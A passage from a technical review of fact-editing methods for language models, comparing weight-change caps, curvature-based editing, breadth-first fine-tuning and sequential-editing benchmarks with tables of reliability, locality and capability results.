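Here $\mathcal{D}_M$ contains the $m$ training sentences for the changed facts, and the norm is the largest change in any single weight. They solved this with projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary Adam step and then moves any weight that has changed by more than the limit back to the limit. For example, if the limit is 0.002 and a step takes a weight from its starting value of 0.500 to 0.5035, the projection moves it back to 0.502.

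The choice of $\delta$ matters a great deal. These are the results for 32 changed facts when they trained block 0 of ordinary BERT-Base:

| Limit $\delta$ | Changed facts | Unchanged facts (28.85% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |
| None | 75.00% | 0.30% |

The best BERT-Base result came from the T-REx-trained model with only the last block trainable. With the cap, accuracy was 77.84% on changed facts and 43.40% on unchanged ones, compared with 82.50% and 1.12% without it. Accuracy on unchanged facts started at 50.50%, so the cap reduced the loss from about 49 points to about seven, but seven points still amounts to thousands of facts lost to change 32. The result is also something of a best case, since Zhu and colleagues picked the $\delta$ that gave the highest average of the two accuracies.

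With the cap in place, training one well-chosen block beat training the whole model, but the best block varied. When 32 facts were changed, it was block 0 in ordinary BERT-Base and block 11 in the T-REx-trained version. In the T-REx-trained model, the best block shifted from the last to the first as the number of changed facts grew towards 2,048. More edits also did more damage. With 512 changed facts and training in block 0, accuracy on unchanged facts was only 21.06% despite the cap. Zhu and colleagues suspected that a single block has too little capacity for so many changes. Researchers have since compared layers in much larger models and found different results.

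### Mixing in unchanged facts

An obvious objection is that the training data contained no unchanged facts, so nothing rewarded the model for keeping them. Zhu and colleagues therefore filled half of each batch with unchanged facts. Without the cap, the model still forgot most of the others. With it, the benefit was small at best:

| Facts changed | Block trained | Edits only: changed / unchanged | Mixed batches: changed / unchanged |
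|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11 | 77.84% / 43.40% | 74.31% / 46.47% |
| 512 | 0 | 72.85% / 21.06% | 73.31% / 18.51% |
| 512 | 5 | 71.09% / 16.19% | 76.04% / 8.73% |
| 512 | 11 | 69.86% / 14.71% | 70.64% / 15.30% |

Only the last row improves on both measures, and by less than a point each. In the 512-fact experiment, the batches were split evenly between changed and unchanged facts, but the model was trained ten times on every sentence about a changed fact and on only about 10% of the available sentences about unchanged facts. Sampling all facts at their natural frequency removed this imbalance, but then accuracy on the changed facts reached only about 50%, the same as for any other fact.

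### FT-L and the cost of a tight cap

The cap on weight change became a standard baseline. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) compared its own learned editor with this baseline and noted that choosing which layers to train takes an extensive search. Meng, Bau and colleagues then narrowed the method to FT-L, which trains only one layer's down-projection and clamps each weight to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value at every step.

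On GPT-2 XL, the cap on weight change raised locality on CounterFact from 40.4% to 70.3%. Reliability stayed at 99.1%, but generalization fell from 87.9% to 48.7%. After one edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the FT-L model responded to one prompt by writing that Curie worked with other scientists on vaccines, but it still wrote about the discovery of radium when given another prompt.

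The settings make this less surprising. Meng, Bau and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 for both models and capped each weight's change at $\varepsilon$ = 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL and 0.00005 for GPT-J. Adam's first step changes every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, which equals the cap in GPT-2 XL and is ten times the cap in GPT-J, where the clamp cuts it back. After one step, FT-L has changed almost every weight in the matrix by the same amount, up or down.

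Too tight a cap blocks the edit, as in the three-feature example. The example with three inputs shows that it also spreads the change. If no weight can move by more than $\delta$, the largest possible change in one output for input $u$ is

$$\delta \sum_j |u_j|$$

which is $4.01\delta$ for the Microsoft prompt. If "Steve Jobs" has to gain one point, no amount of training can succeed with $\delta$ below about 0.25. At exactly that value, the only solution is to move all three weights up to the cap, and this raises the score for the France question by 1.25. A tight cap on individual weights therefore forces the change to spread over all of them, including those that matter mostly to other facts. A looser cap leaves room for a more selective change, but Adam has no particular reason to find it.

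Zhu and colleagues got consistently more stable results by capping the change in each weight than by capping the total squared change, $\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_2 \le \delta$. By the reasoning above, the cap on the total should work better, because it allows large changes in a few weights. An example with one layer and three inputs is evidently too simple to show which cap is better, though it does fit the EVOKE results for FT-L.

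Limits of this kind also work less well when edits accumulate. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied up to 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Fine-tuning without a limit degraded the models immediately. With a limit on the size of the weight change, new edits kept succeeding, but the models soon forgot earlier ones and gradually got worse at ordinary language tasks. If the limit applies to each edit separately, $n$ edits can move a weight by up to $n$ times the limit.

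Researchers still use FT-L as a baseline, but not always with its cap on weight change. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports an "FT-L" that trains one down-projection without the cap. It improved on the untrained model on all three of the paper's datasets but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Because this version has no cap, its scores are evidence about training a single layer but not about limiting weight change.

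### Limits on sensitive directions

A cap on distance treats all weight changes of the same size alike, but some do far more harm than others. Suppose a model is at a minimum of its loss $L_{\text{cap}}$ on some reference text. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ then raises that loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving by 0.1 costs 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second. In large networks most directions are nearly flat, so there should be room to write a new fact without disturbing much else.

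Zhu and colleagues also tried this, using a rough estimate of the curvature in place of their cap, but it did no better. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a better approximation to remove the high-curvature part of the gradient at each step of ordinary fine-tuning. It uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, a relative of the Hessian, instead of the Hessian itself because real language models are not at a minimum of the reference loss.

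Llama-3-8B's down-projections each have about 59 million weights, so the full curvature matrix for one of them would have $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ entries, too many to store. CrispEdit approximates it from two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $S$, with about 220 million entries in total. $A$ records which input directions the reference text uses, and $S$ records which output directions affect the model's predictions. The principal directions of $A$ have sizes $\lambda^{\text{in}}_j$, and those of $S$ have sizes $\lambda^{\text{out}}_i$. The method rewrites the gradient in terms of these directions, deletes every component for which the product $\lambda^{\text{out}}_i \lambda^{\text{in}}_j$ exceeds a threshold, and converts the rest back into a weight update.

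In terms of the interference formula, $-\eta\,(u \cdot v)\,d$, AlphaEdit keeps $u \cdot v$ close to zero for the inputs it has stored. CrispEdit also allows a large $u \cdot v$ if the output moves in a direction $d$ that hardly affects the final predictions. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every change that AlphaEdit's exact constraint allows is also harmless by their measure, but the reverse need not hold.

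They made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored the results with the stricter protocol of Yang, Sun and colleagues. CrispEdit trained the down-projections of five layers, with Wikipedia as the reference text. The table below gives the CounterFact results. Its last column averages five tests covering exam questions, instruction-following, truthfulness, science and school mathematics.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Reliability without question-answering context | Capability |
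|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.3% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 39.7% |
| LoRA | 13.2% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 62.9% |
| Fine-tuning of one tuned layer | 61.1% | 41.6% | 10.9% | 62.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 57.0% | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| CrispEdit | 79.4% | 55.9% | 38.4% | 63.4% |

CrispEdit kept nearly all of the model's capability and took just over three minutes, compared with almost six hours for AlphaEdit. Plain fine-tuning cut the model's mathematics score by three quarters and still failed at most of the edits. A damaged model produces poor text, so protecting general ability also helps reliability. The amount of reference text made little difference to CrispEdit, and 100 samples were enough to preserve most capabilities.

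CrispEdit does poorly when the prompt has no question-answering context. On WikiBigEdit, a third dataset, removing that context lowered CrispEdit's reliability from 77.0% to 28.4%, while AlphaEdit's stayed at about 73%. A CrispEdit variant for sequential editing did better without the context, at 40.8%. This variant adds the curvature of each finished batch to the stored statistics, which protects old edits without keeping their text.

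The capability tests in these experiments show that the model can still do school mathematics, but the comparison also leaves out locality, since it has no questions about neighbours of the edited facts. Changing the weights in a direction that barely affects average loss on Wikipedia text could still strongly affect the model's answer about who founded Amazon.

### Predicting which facts a training run will damage

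The interference formula is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate for a small step. But an edit takes many steps, and the inputs and error signals change along the way. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) tested how far such estimates can be trusted over a whole run.

The researchers fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights using LoRA and plain stochastic gradient descent, usually for 40 steps. In each experiment, they tracked 64 facts that the model should keep. A fact's margin is the difference in log-probability between its right answer and the most likely alternative, so the model has forgotten the fact once the margin falls below zero. To measure how sensitive each margin was, they changed the weights slightly in eight directions and replayed the training.

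The resulting estimates predicted the effects of other small weight changes very well, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 at the learning rate they used for most of these checks. But when they used the estimates to forecast forgetting, all five preregistered forecasts failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the estimates, so accuracy on small changes was of little use there.

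Su and Zhang then aimed for something more modest, an upper limit on the probability that the model forgets a given fact. Training runs differ in the random order of their examples, and the limit covers this variation:

$$U = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\left(V + c\,(a-R)/3\right)}\right)$$

$a$ is roughly the lowest margin that the fact reached in a trial run, $V$ is the expected variance from the random order, and $c$ is the largest effect of a single step. $R$ measures how much the fact's sensitivity changes during training. The method certifies a fact as safe if $U$ is below 5%. For example, with $a = 0.5$ and $V = c = 0.01$, $U$ is about 0.1% if $R = 0.1$ but 88% if $R = 0.45$. If $R$ is as large as $a$, the method cannot certify the fact.

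Su and Zhang tried this in 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. Without $R$, the method certified 81% of the facts that had survived the trial run, but the limit was wrong in 14 of the combinations. With $R$ included, the limit held in all 112, and the models never forgot a certified fact in 34,256 checks, but the method certified only 23.8% of the facts. In the new tests that most closely resemble knowledge editing, with false CounterFact edits and true facts to protect, it certified 3% in one model and 10% in another. Most uncertified facts also survived, so the lack of a certificate is only weak evidence that a fact will be forgotten.

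The training algorithm is the more serious restriction for someone editing a model. With Adam, the effects of the nudges were no longer proportional to the size of the nudges after about ten steps. The guarantee applies only to the simplified model behind the formula, and the experiments that support it for real models used neither Adam nor full fine-tuning.

### Popular facts suffer and spread more errors

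Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* that, among facts a model already answers correctly, popular facts are more at risk than rare ones. They built a network of 432,562 facts in which two facts are neighbours if they share a subject or an answer. A fact counts as popular if many other facts have the same answer.

One study used LoRA to teach false facts to four recent models with 2 to 31 billion weights. The training data for each false fact also included 400 true facts from distant parts of the network of linked facts. After training, the researchers asked about facts one to five links away from the edited fact and counted how many answers had changed from right to wrong. In all four models, answers about popular facts changed from right to wrong more often. Editing a popular fact also tended to spread errors further,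 most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B and less consistently in the other models.

Similar names explain little of this damage. Pairs of subjects with very similar names had an error rate of about 63%, compared with 35% for dissimilar ones, but made up less than 1% of the 139,000 pairs. The correlation between name similarity and error was only 0.05. The interference formula depends on similarity inside the model, and spelling is a poor measure of that. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share more of the model's retrieval mechanism with other facts. In the three models they examined, editing a popular fact changed the attention to neighbouring subjects more than editing a rare one did. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

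Their remedy limits changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights. It adds a penalty to the loss whenever the edited model's predictions on a few chosen facts, the anchors, drift from those of the original. On Qwen3.5-9B, the choice of anchors made a difference:

| Anchors | Error rate one link away | Error rate five links away | Average over all distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
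| Random facts | 82.0% | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| Rare facts | 92.5% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| Popular facts | 81.1% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

With popular anchors, which did best on average, the model still lost two thirds of the facts it had known. Error rates this high five links from the edit suggest general damage more than damage spreading from one fact to the next. Scoring required an exact match with an accepted answer, so some errors may be correct answers worded differently.

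In a separate test with 100 CounterFact edits made together, popular anchors reduced the error rate from 89.9% to 72.1% on Qwen3.5-9B and from 76.5% to 55.7% on Gemma-4-31B. On another dataset, MQuAKE-CF, popular anchors reduced Gemma's error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, but random anchors raised it to 35.1%, so a poor choice of anchors can increase errors.

### When the old answer survives

An edit can damage facts that should stay, and it can also fail to remove the fact it replaces. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, and later trained them on a new answer. They used full fine-tuning on eight models from four families, with ten paraphrases of each fact.

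When asked an open question, the models switched to the new answer and almost never gave the old one. But when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they could answer yes for both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. An ordinary reliability test would miss it, because the test only checks the answer the model produces. In the running example, the edited model would name Steve Jobs as Microsoft's founder and still answer yes when asked whether Bill Gates founded it.

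They found a weaker version of the pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using the weekly US song chart. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song for a chart position if it had held that position the week before or after than if it was picked at random from the top ten. This is less direct evidence, because the wrong song did hold the position in a nearby week and a model might simply confuse the dates.

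One explanation is that the loss function trains the model to give the new answer to the question in the training text, but not to reject the old answer. Nothing in that text indicates that the old answer is now false. A limit on weight change cannot teach the model to reject it, because the limit only keeps the model close to the version that gave the old answer.

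## How do the training examples and their order change the result?

Besides limiting weight change, an experimenter can change the training text and the order of training. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues argue that order is a main reason why fine-tuning did so badly in earlier editing research. They examined the code behind those experiments and found that it trained on one edit until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. This order, which they call depth-first, imitates facts arriving one at a time. Fine-tuning for other purposes is normally breadth-first, passing over the whole dataset several times, usually in small shuffled batches.

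### How a later edit overwrites an earlier one

Suppose one edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft and a second makes Bill Gates the founder of Apple. As in the three-feature example, the weights on a prompt's features add up to the change in the score for "Steve Jobs". The first edit must raise this score by 6 on the Microsoft prompt, and the second must lower it by 6 on the Apple prompt. Both prompts contain the feature "founder".

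| Stage of training | Weight on Microsoft | Weight on founder | Weight on Apple | Change on the Microsoft question | Change on the Apple question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first edit | 3 | 3 | 0 | +6 | +3 |
| After the second edit | 3 | −1.5 | −4.5 | +1.5 | −6 |
| After many passes over both | 6 | 0 | −6 | +6 | −6 |

Depth-first training stops at the second row. The first edit raised the score on the Apple question by 3, so the second has to lower it by 9. Half of that reduction comes from changing the shared weight, which leaves only 1.5 of the 6 points on the Microsoft question. The model has probably gone back to answering "Bill Gates".

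Breadth-first training keeps returning to both edits until the weights fit both. The weight on "founder" also ends at zero, so the answer to the question about Amazon's founder doesn't change. The second edit happened to supply the contrast that the first one lacked. With one fact and one prompt, there is only one example to train on, so the two orders are identical and changing the order can't fix the kind of overfitting to a single edit that EVOKE measured.

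### 1,000 edits in both orders

Yang and colleagues compared the two orders on 1,000 edits from ZsRE and 1,000 from CounterFact, using three models and four fine-tuning methods. They trained on one example at a time in both orders and kept the other settings the same. These are the ZsRE results for FT-M and AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, with the depth-first figure before the arrow and the breadth-first figure after it:

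| Model and method | Reliability | Generalization | Capability | Capability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FT-M | 75.3% → 99.7% | 67.2% → 91.8% | 28.3% → 39.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, AdaLoRA | 3.8% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 69.7% | 44.8% → 49.9% | 57.3% |
| Mistral-7B, FT-M | 41.1% → 100.0% | 24.6% → 83.5% | 18.1% → 15.6% | 44.8% |
| Mistral-7B, AdaLoRA | 2.5% → 88.5% | 2.4% → 74.7% | 25.4% → 41.3% | 44.8% |
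| Qwen2.5-7B, FT-M | 58.7% → 99.8% | 34.6% → 77.6% | 25.4% → 34.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdaLoRA | 3.4% → 90.6% | 2.5% → 54.0% | 53.5% → 51.2% | 58.5% |

The model learned almost nothing with the other two methods in either order. The version of FT-L in this experiment computes the loss only on the last token of the answer, so the model never learns to begin the answer, and reliability stayed below 1%. RoseLoRA changes very few weights, and its reliability was 4.1% at best.

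FT-M's success was measured separately on five groups of the 1,000 ZsRE edits to check that overwriting was the cause. After depth-first training, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer for 51% of the first group, 71%, 76% and 86% of the next three, and 96% of the last. After five breadth-first passes, it did so for 97% to 99% of each group.

Changing the order helped capability much less. Even when trained breadth-first, FT-M lost a large part of its capability on all three models. Larger batches prevented most of this loss. As the batch size grew, FT-M's capability rose above AdaLoRA's, while generalization fell slightly. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to steadier updates, since averaging over a batch reduces the noise in single-example gradients. The number of steps may also matter. One pass over 1,000 edits takes 1,000 steps with single examples but only ten with batches of 100.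 Adam moves weights with steady gradients by about the learning rate at every step, so fewer steps may change the weights less overall. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

### From 3,000 edits to 100,000

Their full method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training and batches with a search for the best layer to train. They compared it with six other editors on 3,000 edits from each of ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, a collection of real facts from Wikipedia. The models generated their answers without teacher forcing. Two of the six editors are newer than those described so far. RLEdit is a learned editor trained by reinforcement learning, and UltraEdit calculates its weight changes with fairly simple linear algebra.

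| Editor, 3,000 ZsRE edits | Llama-3-8B: reliability / generalization / capability | Mistral-7B: reliability / generalization / capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / – / 57.3% | – / – / 44.8% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% / 23.3% / 25.7% | 24.3% / 19.6% / 18.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% / 40.6% / 54.7% | 3.3% / 3.0% / 15.1% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% / 59.4% / 57.4% | 26.1% / 19.5% / 21.3% |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% / 22.7% / 55.9% | 40.4% / 23.4% / 44.2% |
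| LocFT-BF | 99.0% / 75.8% / 57.0% | 98.9% / 49.6% / 42.7% |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 33.7 percentage points, and the best generalization in six. On Llama-3-8B, it took 0.27 seconds per ZsRE edit, compared with 12.3 for AlphaEdit. In a separate test with 930 medical facts, its reliability was about 98% on all three models.

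Two details of the training text affected these scores. First, earlier editing code had left out the marker that signals the end of an answer, which helps explain why edited models so often continued past the right answer. Yang and colleagues added the marker to the edit targets for every method. Second, LocFT-BF generalized worst on CounterFact, at 11.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. CounterFact's generalization questions put irrelevant text in front of the training prompt, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit train on copies with random text in front. When LocFT-BF trained on five such copies per edit, its generalization rose to 44.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 33.2% to 50.9% on Llama-3-8B, ahead of both MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

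The next experiments used more edits and larger models. With up to 100,000 ZsRE edits on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, LocFT-BF's reliability stayed close to 100% and the models largely kept their capability, whereas models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit lost capability sharply after 20,000 edits. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, reliability after 1,000 edits was at least 98.6% at every size, but generalization fell from 83.4% in the smallest model to between 65% and 70% in the two largest.

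The largest test involved 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-weight model. Reliability was 99.8%, and capability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. Generalization was 57.6%, so the model answered about two in five of the rephrased questions incorrectly.

### The need to keep old edits

Breadth-first training returns to earlier edits, so those edits must be stored. Yang and colleagues propose adding each new edit to a growing dataset and fine-tuning again, or collecting new edits and retraining once per group. They say this takes little compute, which is true when edits are grouped. At 0.27 seconds per edit, and if the time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, retraining after every 100 edits would take about three and a half hours in total by the 3,000th edit. Retraining on the whole dataset after every single edit would take about 14 days.

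The comparison with other editing methods is also uneven. Researchers call the 3,000-edit test sequential, but LocFT-BF has access to all the edits throughout training. Most of the other methods work through the edits one group at a time, which is harder. Part of LocFT-BF's lead may therefore come from access to earlier edits rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Experiments on locate-then-edit methods support the same conclusion. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), methods that account for earlier edits kept working for thousands of edits, while the others typically degraded after a few hundred. The best method was a sequential form of MEMIT designed to be equivalent to making all the edits in one batch.

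### Locality after breadth-first training

Yang and colleagues report no test of neighbouring facts for LocFT-BF. In an appendix, they explain that they measured capability instead of locality because they consider it a more direct and rigorous check for damage. It therefore remains unclear whether breadth-first training solves the original problem.

Jeong and colleagues filled this gap in 2026. The "ordinary loss" in their tests of OVERTONE and KLOD was LocFT-BF, applied to the layers Yang and colleagues had chosen, with 3,000 edits from each dataset.

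| Model and dataset | LocFT-BF: reliability | LocFT-BF: locality | UltraEdit: reliability | UltraEdit: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 99.8% | 1.9% | 35.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 99.6% | 8.1% | 41.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 99.9% | 51.2% | 63.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 99.9% | 68.7% | 58.6% | 74.9% |

On CounterFact, the edited Llama-3-8B learned almost every new fact but also changed almost every answer about other subjects. Three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same locality. AlphaEdit did better on locality but still scored only 15.8%. Locality is higher on ZsRE, probably because its locality questions are less closely related to the edits.

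Capability also fell in one case, from 62.1% to 41.9% on Llama-3-8B after the CounterFact edits, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured almost no change (57.3% to 57.1%). Both papers used the same five kinds of task, and capability survived the ZsRE edits in both, so the difference may come from some detail of the CounterFact runs. When Jeong and colleagues continued to 150,000 ZsRE edits, LocFT-BF's locality dropped to roughly 30%.

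Breadth-first training looked better than this in the two-edit example because the second edit pulled the shared weight back to zero. Three thousand unrelated edits offset each other in this way only by chance, since they all train the model to change an answer rather than keep one.

### Adding facts that should stay the same

Gangadhar and Stratos had already tried the obvious remedy in 2024. They started from simple fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the whole sentence "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo", and made three changes:

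- They computed the loss only on the answer, "Nintendo", so the model no longer learned to produce the prompt.
- For each edit, they added 15 copies of the prompt with text that the unedited model had generated in front.
- They added 20 facts per edit that should stay as they were, such as "Crate & Barrel was founded in Chicago". They drew these at random from the dataset's training portion and removed any that appeared in the test.

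This turned 10,000 edits into 360,000 training sentences. Training GPT-J on them with LoRA took two to two and a half hours on eight GPUs. On CounterFact, the three changes had quite different effects:

| Training of GPT-J | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Whole sentence | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% |
| Answer only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
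| Answer only, with copies | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| Answer only, with copies and unedited facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |
| MEMIT, for comparison | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Nearly all the improvement in locality came from the unedited facts, and nearly all the improvement in generalization came from the copies. The copies are not true paraphrases, but they begin with irrelevant text, as CounterFact's test prompts do, so the training and test prompts resemble each other. On ZsRE, computing the loss on the answer alone raised locality from 21.4% to 32.9%, and the full method reached 35.6%. The unedited model scored only 27.0%, so the training must also have made the model better at answering this type of question.

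These results look inconsistent with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found little benefit from mixing unchanged facts into BERT's training. Gangadhar and Stratos used a much larger model, many more unchanged facts per edit, and CounterFact's looser scoring. No experiment has shown which of these differences matters.

Training on unedited facts also helps with a single edit, where order has no effect. Gangadhar and Stratos tested this on GPT-2 XL, replacing the random facts with the 15 most similar to the edit, as measured by a text-similarity model. CounterFact locality was 69.0%, compared with 40.4% for ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and generalization was about the same. ROME still did better on both, with 75.4% locality and 96.4% generalization. Similar facts worked better than random ones, which is consistent with the three-feature example.

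The full method damaged the model's writing. Gangadhar and Stratos measured fluency by how varied the words and phrases in the generated text are, and it fell from 622 to 352, a sign of heavy repetition. When they gave 10% of the loss weight to predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, fluency recovered to 609, and their combined score for reliability, generalization and locality fell only from 86.5 to 84.8. They didn't test general capabilities, and said their method could not yet preserve them.

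Zhang, Wang and colleagues have since used anchors to apply a similar idea to newer models. Yang and colleagues tested the copies with random text in front but did not test the unedited facts, so nobody has yet reported how the two halves of the 2024 method would affect LocFT-BF's locality.

### Twenty invented facts, written one at a time

Someone who can't keep old edits has to train depth-first, and then the wording of the examples makes a large difference. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA module on each fact and merged it into the model's weights before moving to the next.

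The training data came in two versions. The repeated version had the same statement many times in two fixed formats. The varied version had 24 examples per fact, including rewordings, question-answer pairs, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions were new. Some tested recall of the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, for example to judge whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer counted as correct only if it reached the right conclusion, but a separate, more lenient score also gave credit for stating the relevant fact.

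Right after learning one fact from repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 points lower on the strict measure than on the lenient one. They could recite the fact but often couldn't apply it. Varied examples cut this gap to 3 or 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 brought no consistent improvement. A set of 24 different questions and rewordings, without any worked consequences, reduced the gap to 5.4 points, so the varied examples did not help only by containing the test answers.

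O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned a model on twenty facts, one after another. The model then answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly if it had learned each fact from a repeated statement, and 46% if it had learned each from varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. The researchers also tried distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. With the varied prompts, the distilled model answered 13% to 31% of the questions correctly, depending on the method.

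A further experiment separated the data for an old fact from the data for the facts that follow it. The researchers wrote one of 24 facts into the model, followed by the same ten later facts, and varied the two kinds of data independently. The table gives the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly:

| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
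|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). The examples used for the first fact made no clear difference, so training on varied examples of one fact does little to protect it when the next fact is trained on less varied ones.

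The wrong answers suggest that the damage comes from overfitting to the edit. O'Neill and colleagues picked out 54 cases in which, after repeated-statement training, the model failed every question about an earlier fact. In 68.8% of the wrong answers, the model included something from a fact it had learned later.

In the same 54 cases, the model still gave the original statement a higher log-probability than it had before learning the old fact, and the median case kept 69% of the initial gain. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model lost access to the old facts but did not erase them. They acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, since they did not show that anyone could recover the answers.

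Varied examples may help partly because they change the weights less. Twenty-four steps on one sentence push the weights in much the same direction every time, and O'Neill and colleagues report that this changes the weights more in total than 24 steps on varied examples. They did not control for this difference. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a small set of mathematics, exam and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the twenty facts.

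This finding also appears to conflict with EVOKE, where paraphrases alone made overfitting worse, but the two experiments measured different things. EVOKE tested MEMIT on whether the new answer turned up where it didn't belong, while O'Neill and colleagues tested fine-tuning on whether the model could use and retain invented facts. Their test has no questions about real facts close to the invented ones, such as the melting point of an ordinary metal, so varied examples could have improved retention without improving locality.

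### How long edits last

Fine-tuning in sequence causes the same problem in models that also process images. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught models to name photographed objects, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. One of their methods fine-tuned the down-projection of the last language layer for up to 30 steps per edit. This method corrected every mistake when they made each edit on its own. When they made the edits in sequence, scores had dropped sharply by 50 edits, and at 250 the average over all measures was close to zero in both Qwen3-VL models.

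To find out whether the 4-billion-weight model was forgetting, Nikandrou and colleagues compared its reliability on the earliest and latest quarters of the edits. It scored 19.2% on the earliest and 54.4% on the latest, and Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with text. Nikandrou and colleagues attribute these figures only to the final version of the model, but they probably come from before the collapse, because a model that scores near zero on everything could not get 54.4%. WISE, which stores edits in a separate copy of some weights, did not show this pattern. It scored 29.6% on the earliest edits and 24.8% on the latest. The study confirms the problem in a new kind of model but didn't test the remedy, breadth-first training.

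Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, measured forgetting in finer detail. They applied up to 500 edits in sequence and, after every ten, tested all the earlier ones, so they could plot accuracy on an edit against the number of edits made after it. In the simpler half of the benchmark, each edit changes a person's age, and the test question is of the form "How old is Mike Rivera?" They tested MEMIT, WISE, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit but not fine-tuning.

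AlphaEdit retained these facts best, but how well it did so depended on the model. Its accuracy halved after 39 further edits in Llama-3-8B and after 236 in Llama-3.1-8B. In a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model, its accuracy hardly fell and averaged 97.9% on earlier edits. Rewording the questions, for example to "What is Mike Rivera's age?", lowered accuracy in that model by 93 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on earlier edits averaged 88.5%, and rewording lowered it by 56 points. Rewording lowered the other editors' accuracy less, mostly because they had retained so little.

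The second half of ForgetBench asks multiple-choice questions about events in a simulated social network. UltraEdit averaged between 51% and 76% accuracy on earlier edits in this half, though it had kept less than 7% of the ages in every model. Some of this increase comes from the four-option format, since guessing gives 25%. Gu and colleagues also think that the connections between people and events give a model more than one way to reach an answer.

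## Which layers should be updated?

Freezing most layers saves memory and avoids the side effects of changing those layers, but it doesn't guarantee less damage overall. When Zhu and colleagues trained a single block of BERT without limiting how much its weights could change, the model lost nearly all its other facts.

The interference formula for a whole network shows why. Let $g_l$ be the gradient of the edit loss with respect to the weights of layer $l$, $v_l$ the gradient of some other answer's score, and $S$ the set of trainable layers. Dividing the shift in the other score by the fall in the edit loss gives the side effect per unit of progress on the edit:

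$$\frac{\left|\sum_{l\in S} g_l\cdot v_l\right|}{\sum_{l\in S}\lVert g_l\rVert^2}$$

Freezing a layer removes a term from the top and another from the bottom. The remaining layers then have to move further to make the same edit. Here is an example with three layers and invented numbers:

| Trainable layers | Fall in edit loss per step | Shift in the other score per step | Shift by the time the loss has fallen by 1 |
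|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| Early only | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.8 |
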